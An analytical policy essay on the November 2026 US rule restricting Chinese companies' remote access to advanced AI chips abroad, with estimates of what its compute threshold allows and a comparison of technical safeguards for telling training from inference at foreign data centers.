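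Since November 2023, a Chinese company has needed a license to buy advanced chips even if it puts them in another country, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated this in guidance on May 31, because some exporters might have thought that the requirement lapsed with the Diffusion Rule. A Chinese company therefore needed a license to own a data center with advanced chips in Malaysia, but not to be the only customer of a Malaysian company that owned the same chips.

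Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained models on about 300 rented Nvidia servers, and planned to take the resulting weights home. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

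The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its foreign Nvidia chips. If that is right, Moonshot does much of its development on rented chips, because losing chips that only served users would not delay new models so much. The report does not separate training from rollouts and experiments.

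These cases show that developers who are short of chips will train in foreign data centers if they can rent them, and that moving the data and weights is easy, since both can be carried in a suitcase. They don't show that operators broke promises to stick to inference, because no one seems to have asked them for any.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

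Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, either at one data center or across several "linked" data centers that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. The control still covers an American chip when it is put into a foreign-made server.

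The rule also applies if a data center starts supplying that much computing power to Chinese companies after its chips arrive. Its owner or operator then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already doing so must get a license by February 17, 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

This is the kind of conversion that worries an exporter, but the rule defines it by customer. A Malaysian data center that switches from Malaysian to Chinese customers needs a license under this control, even if it still does only inference. It does not need one to switch from answering Malaysians' questions to training a Malaysian model.

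The rule's license requirement applies equally to training and running advanced models, although the rule's summary says that the restrictions will make it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips to train them. The requirement follows the broader reasoning in the rule's fuller explanation, which covers computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models" (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the administration's name for AI). The explanation adds that running such models can also support cyberattacks and weapons development.

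The one exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these systems less of a threat. They run on the same chips as language models, so a company could claim the exception for thousands of chips and later train a language model on them. To enforce the exception, BIS would need to know what the chips are running.

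A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also formally ended most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster lists two parts that remain: an exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of US controls over chips made abroad with American technology.

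### What 12 million TPP can do

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 758 chips. Together they perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second at their rated speed. At 40 percent utilization over 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, they perform

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.40 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A Chinese company could use this much computing power without its supplier needing a license. That is enough to train Ant Group's Ling-Plus in about two months, but a frontier training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 50 years.

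For inference, the same 758 chips could generate about 46 billion tokens a day with Llama 3-70B at 10 percent of their rated speed, enough for some 90 million answers of 500 tokens. Many companies could run their whole service with less capacity. In practice, a mid-sized business that serves users could stay under the threshold, while a company that trains large models would exceed it. The threshold therefore separates training from inference to some extent, even though it doesn't depend on how the customer uses the chips. But the operator of a very popular chatbot would also need a license, and a small reinforcement learning project would not.

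It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000, so 200 of them reach 12 million. An operator that rented out three full racks would exceed the limit. The GB300's advantage over the B200 is smaller in 16-bit arithmetic than in TPP, so a customer that trains in 16-bit numbers gets less computing from the same allowance.

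The rule appears not to cover H20s, because it applies to chips in the categories that the 2023 limits defined, which exclude the H20. A foreign data center filled with H20s could generate text or rollouts for Chinese developers without falling under the rule.

### Staying below the threshold

A Chinese developer could also rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. None of the ten sites would exceed 12 million TPP, but together they would have 7,500 chips. If rollouts take 65 percent of the chip time, as estimated earlier, and these chips only generated rollouts, they could fully supply a learner with about 4,000 H100s in China.

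Whether those sites are "linked" may depend on how BIS reads its definition. Cursor's rollout sites worked on one model but had no direct connection to the learner, and they did not balance workloads or replicate data as a single system. Sites that use DiLoCo to exchange weight updates are closer to the definition, though the customer's software would connect them, possibly without the operators knowing. An exporter needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use.

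The low threshold makes this kind of evasion tedious on a large scale. To assemble the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a developer would need more than 130 separate sites, and each additional supplier would increase the chance that someone notices. With a threshold of 100 million TPP, the developer would have needed only 16 sites.

### Objections to the rule

Some critics have questioned how the rule came about. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. BIS made the statement during a dispute over Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict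 Nvidia's sales to the company, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to protect relations with China, according to ABC News. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024. The rule's origin matters for enforcement because BIS has to judge each application using a test it did not design.

Lawyers for the industry object to other parts. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals significant but "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions had good reason to believe they were acting legally. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be central to the public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers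 from the rest. If many do so, BIS will more easily see how much computing power those customers use.

Many members of Congress want stricter controls. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would write control over remote access into law. Senate bills would let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China and would require Commerce to track chips after export. A statute would be harder to reverse than an interim rule, which matters after the changes in H20 policy.

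### From purpose to quantity and customers

In May 2025, US policy required suppliers renting out chips to ask whether a Chinese customer would train a model and what the model was for. Since November 2026, they have instead had to ask who owns the customer and how much computing power it gets. These facts are easier to establish from contracts and invoices than the customer's purpose, and they don't change if the customer switches from inference to reinforcement learning.

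Earlier rules also set limits by size or quantity. The 2022 rules restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, and the Diffusion Rule would have capped exports to whole countries. Intended use still matters. Military use remains a ground for refusal, recommender systems have an exception, and officials who decide case by case can still ask applicants what they plan to run.

The change mostly concerns China. None of these rules generally forbids companies in friendly countries from training models on chips they bought for inference, although individual licenses may do so. An exporter can now invoke a rule against a Chinese developer renting a data center in the Gulf, but to prevent the Gulf owner from training its own frontier model, it has to rely on the license terms and its ability to check compliance.

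## Monitoring use, and safeguards that do not depend on it

An exporter that allows inference at a foreign site but forbids training has to find out whether the chips are being used for training. Inspectors could read the operator's code, but companies and governments guard it closely. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that an outsider could measure without seeing the software, the model or the data.

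### What an outsider could measure

Nvidia's chips report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and some of their data traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to identify training with 98.2 percent accuracy over their test set, though accuracy was lower for some disguised workloads.

Training leaves a trace in energy use because its backward pass requires twice the arithmetic of the forward pass and so switches more transistors. Training on a text therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model over it once. Training then updates the model's weights, which inference does not do.

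In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured these phases from outside the chip by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the weight update, which moves a lot of data but needs little arithmetic.

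An exporter is more likely to get a meter on a building's power supply than a probe on every chip. A building meter can register the power swings of conventional training, which repeat about once a second, while inference has no such rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built software that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of meter readings taken twice a second.

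The false-alarm rate was 1 percent, which would mean about three false alarms a day at a site checked every five minutes. When the researchers combined a full day's readings, they got 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. All of this data came from a computer model, and they have not yet tried the method at a real data center. The method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so some bulk inference jobs could set it off. Power readings are less useful for measuring how much computing a site has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the readings put only a weak limit on how much of it could have been undeclared.

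Training and inference differ far more in the traffic between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the example of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In conventional training, each group of 128 H100s has to send about 810 gigabytes of corrections every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. A group that only ran the model would take in about 85 kilobytes of text a second, around 1.5 million times less. Low-communication training narrows the gap. Scher and Thiergart allow for it cutting training traffic 10,000-fold, which still leaves training with about 150 times as much traffic as inference.

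Memory use is weaker evidence, because training fills memory with optimizer states but an inference server can fill the same space with users' conversations. Changes to the stored weights would be better evidence of training, but the verifier would need a way to check the chip's memory, and Scher and Thiergart write that it is unclear how to do this or how reliable it would be.

They rate each method's feasibility as high, medium or low, assuming that a well-funded government is trying to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses four levels of readiness: deployable now, near-term, in need of research, and speculative.

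| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting links between groups of chips | High | Near-term with external equipment, speculative if built into chips |
| Measuring power draw | Medium | Deployable as a rough measure, near-term for identifying AI training |
| Checking weights for changes | Medium | Needs research (for saved copies of the weights) |
| Classifying work from several signals | High, if inspectors can first match the signals to the code | Deployable with a cooperative operator, near-term otherwise |
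| Blocking the backward pass in software | Low | Not rated |

Blocking the backward pass gets the lowest rating because the backward pass uses much the same mathematics as the forward pass. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to forbid one and allow the other.

### Why a correct answer can mislead

Even a classifier that never makes a mistake would correctly label a chip generating rollouts as doing inference, because the chip runs only forward passes. The rollouts may still go to a learner in another country, which uses them to train a model.

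Rollouts take about 65 percent of the chip time, so 20,000 H100s licensed for inference could supply a learner of about 10,800 H100s if they generated rollouts full-time. The exporter's monitoring would show only inference on the 20,000 chips.

Gholipour and colleagues note that rollouts are "not ordinary serving", because the developer must keep generating new ones as the weights change. The two differ in purpose and in timing over hours or days, but the classifiers use seconds or minutes of activity on a chip.

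No published study seems to have tested whether a monitor can tell rollouts from ordinary inference. Rahman and Tajdari list 352 inference runs, including 264 with language models, but no rollouts. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference and three kinds of fine-tuning. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a service answering users' requests. All three studies are about detecting whether chips are training, and a correct detector would not flag chips used only for rollouts. Ansari warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as the two converge.

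### Signs that inference serves a training run

To find rollouts, a verifier has to look at the site's connections with the outside world. The most distinctive sign is how often new weights arrive. A company serving users may change its model every few weeks or months, whereas in reinforcement learning the rollout chips usually get new weights after every update. In an eight-chip test described in *ScaleRLT* (2026), new weights arrived every 70 to 196 seconds, depending on the software. With a very large model, updates can be hours apart.

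These updates could stand out in a site's incoming traffic. At Scher and Thiergart's rate, 2,000 H100s serving users would take in about 115 gigabytes of text a day. Updating a trillion-parameter model with 20 to 100 gigabytes of weight changes every four hours would add 120 to 600 gigabytes a day, in six bursts. Checking the stored weights for changes would also reveal the updates, even though the site's chips don't compute them.

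Frequent updates are strong evidence of reinforcement learning, but rare ones do not rule it out. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a method with only four rollout stages per run, each followed by 1,024 updates to the model. The tests used four chips, so it is uncertain whether the method would work at the frontier. A site that generates training text with a fixed teacher model needs no new weights.

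The verifier can also look at where the outputs go. Rollouts go to one learner, usually with the probability of each token attached, rather than to many users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting devices on a data center's outside connections to record its traffic for later checks. Outputs sent to a single destination may still be for users, though, because many businesses buy model outputs in bulk and pass them to users through their own servers.

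Another proposal, from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), is for a verifier to check outputs by rerunning a random sample of the inference an operator has declared. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a rerun can reproduce the output exactly if the verifier knows the conditions of the original run. A match proves that the declared computation took place, but not whether the output was an answer to a customer or a rollout used for training. Prompts give better evidence of training, because reinforcement learning typically repeats the same problem 8 or 16 times in a batch. But some customers also request many attempts at one question, and reading prompts intrudes on users' privacy.

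A verifier can still check whether a customer trains models, has a learner elsewhere, and has enough users to explain the computing power it buys. Ansari rates identity checks on large buyers as near-term and describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours without looking at its code or data. These checks work best against a customer with no large service of its own. They are less useful for a company like OpenAI, which both serves users and trains models, and could run inference for both purposes at the same site.

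All of these checks depend to some degree on the operator's honesty. Ansari's *Beyond Training* reviews 20 ways to govern inference and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but none would be adequate against a capable government that ran the service itself. An American cloud company could therefore use these methods to check its tenants in Abu Dhabi, but the US government would learn much less from them about a data center run by the UAE government.

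A license that forbids only "training" would still let an operator sell rollouts for training elsewhere. It could instead forbid supplying outputs to train any model without approval, and require the operator to report its customers and every change of model weights. Inspectors could then compare those reports with the site's traffic.

### Six safeguards compared

Other safeguards limit what a site could do whatever its chips are running. Each of them closes a different route to training.

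| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost in adoption | In use today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on quantity | A frontier pretraining run | Smaller runs, and rollouts or training text up to the cap | Small until demand reaches the cap | In some US rules |
| Ownership and operation by the exporter's companies | Conversion by the host's own companies | Seizure by the host, and tenants who train | Hosts want chips of their own | Yes, at some Gulf sites |
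| Renting instead of selling | Further use after the service ends | Training and rollouts until then | Customers can lose access at any time | Yes |
| Limits on links between chips | Pretraining across groups of chips | Training text, and small runs within a group | Hard to serve images and video | Not as a general export condition |
| Staged deliveries | Conversion of chips not yet delivered | Any use of chips already there | Slower and less certain growth | Informally |
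| Chip licenses that expire | All large-scale use after expiry | Any use before expiry, and older chips | Hosts depend on foreign approval | No |

### Caps and staged deliveries

A cap limits exports to an amount of computing power that would be tolerable even if the recipient used all of it for training. About 75,000 chips like Nvidia's B200 could do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 100 days. That is a tenth of the largest run expected by December 2026, if growth continued on its earlier trend.

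Running Llama 3-70B at 10 percent of their rated speed, the same chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, enough for 20 answers of 500 tokens for each of a billion people. AI agents use far more tokens. If an hour of skilled work takes a few million tokens, 10 trillion would cover only a few million hours of work a day. A cap that hardly affects chatbots could therefore hold back a country that relies heavily on agents. The exporter could raise the cap as frontier training runs grow and still keep its lead.

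A cap also limits substitution, provided it counts memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic. Otherwise it could let in too many chips like the H20. The November 2026 threshold works like a cap on Chinese customers, but the AI Diffusion Rule's country-wide limits never took effect.

To enforce a cap, the exporter has to know how many chips a country has and where they are. Ansari rates physical inspections as deployable and chip registries as near-term. Software could also measure how quickly a chip answers servers at known locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

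Staged deliveries limit the damage if a recipient breaks its promises. Suppose an exporter agrees to send 300,000 chips in six equal batches, finds a violation after the second, and stops shipping. The recipient then has 100,000 chips instead of 300,000. The exporter still has to decide what counts as a violation, but it can use facts such as the number of chips, their owner and the list of customers, which are easier to check than the purpose of a computation.

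The threat to withhold chips is strongest at the beginning. A recipient that plans to convert the site to training has good reason to comply until the last batch arrives, but less afterward unless it also wants the next generation of chips. Staged delivery also leaves investors and customers unsure whether the site will reach its planned size. The United States already has some of this influence without a formal schedule, because Gulf approvals have come in parts and G42's exemption from licensing has to be renewed in April 2027.

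### Ownership and renting

When companies from the exporting country run a site, that country's government can demand their records and punish them under its own laws. The companies' engineers control the software and decide who may use it. A host that wants to convert the site to training must first take it over, which the exporter would notice. This arrangement covers generating rollouts and training text as well as pretraining, as long as the companies check their tenants.

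American ownership does little for a host country that wants to build its own models. Ansari reports that many countries worry about American dominance and "AI protectionism". The UAE agreement tried to address such concerns by reserving a fifth of the chips for G42, but ownership gives Washington the least protection in that part of the deal.

Cloud companies that rent out chips already record chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth for billing and maintenance, and they can suspend an account immediately. Ansari rates both the records and the suspensions as deployable now.

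Closing an account does not recover training text that the customer has already copied, and a customer turned away by one provider may find another. A country can also serve its users from rented chips abroad and use its own chips for training. Renting reduces adoption mostly among hospitals, banks and government agencies, which may not want to depend on a service that a foreign government can order shut.

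### Limits on links

Scher and Thiergart propose arranging chips in "pods" of about 128. Chips within a pod would have fast links to each other, but each pod's connection to everything outside would carry only 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, which is enough for text. Training across pods would take roughly 100 times as long as the developer wanted, even with methods that cut traffic 10,000-fold. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code.

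Loading Llama 3.1 through such a connection would take about 75 days, so the paper suggests opening a fast link occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. In reinforcement learning, a 20-gigabyte weight update would take nearly two days to arrive at 1 megabit a second. If rollout chips waited for the fast link instead, and each training step took four hours, their weights would be up to 12 updates old, while developers often accept a lag of two to five. The limit would therefore hinder rollouts for very large models but hardly affect a 7-billion-parameter model, whose update of about 108 megabytes takes 14 minutes.

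The proposal is weakest against the generation of training text, which requires no weight updates and produces output small enough to send through the slow link. Scher and Thiergart concede that their limits would not stop this kind of inference if it came to account for most of the compute used in training. A pod can also train a model by itself. In 100 days, 128 H100s at 40 percent utilization perform about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as was used to train Covenant-72B. That is far below the frontier, but newer chips would raise the figure, so pod size should be limited by computing power as well as number of chips.

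A looser limit would be much less effective. Ansari describes an earlier proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the US export-control agency, to allow traffic of up to 1 gigabyte a second outside a pod. Scher and Thiergart estimate that low-communication training needs about 13 megabytes a second, so the proposed limit would allow about 75 times that much. Ansari also cites doubts that network limits will stay useful as training methods improve. But a strict limit could rule out images and video, which many customers want, so it suits a site built for text better than a general-purpose cloud.

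### Licenses that expire

When a legal license such as G42's exemption expires, the holder can't buy more chips, but the ones it already has keep running. A license built into the chip would stop or slow the chip itself unless an authority renewed it. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid license falls to 1 percent of its performance, so 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000.

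A built-in license could stop training, rollouts, the generation of training text, and substitution, because a chip whose license had run out would slow down whatever it was doing. It would also address the main weakness of ownership by the exporter's companies, which is that a government could seize their data center. The seized chips would work only until their licenses ran out. Shorter licenses would leave less time for training after a seizure, but they would also make customers more anxious about interruptions.

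The technology is not ready. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the parts, such as secret keys built into the chip and software that checks its own integrity, but Nvidia designed them for cloud security, not to resist an owner who physically attacks the chip. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing research, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and that chips with them would take another four years to become widespread. If work started now, these chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Chips delivered to the Gulf before then would mostly lack the feature.

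Politics may be the harder obstacle. A country that buys such chips gives a foreign authority the power to shut down services its economy depends on, which is why Ansari calls remote disablement politically speculative. Sharing the power to renew licenses among several governments might reassure buyers, but nobody has worked out in detail how to do this.
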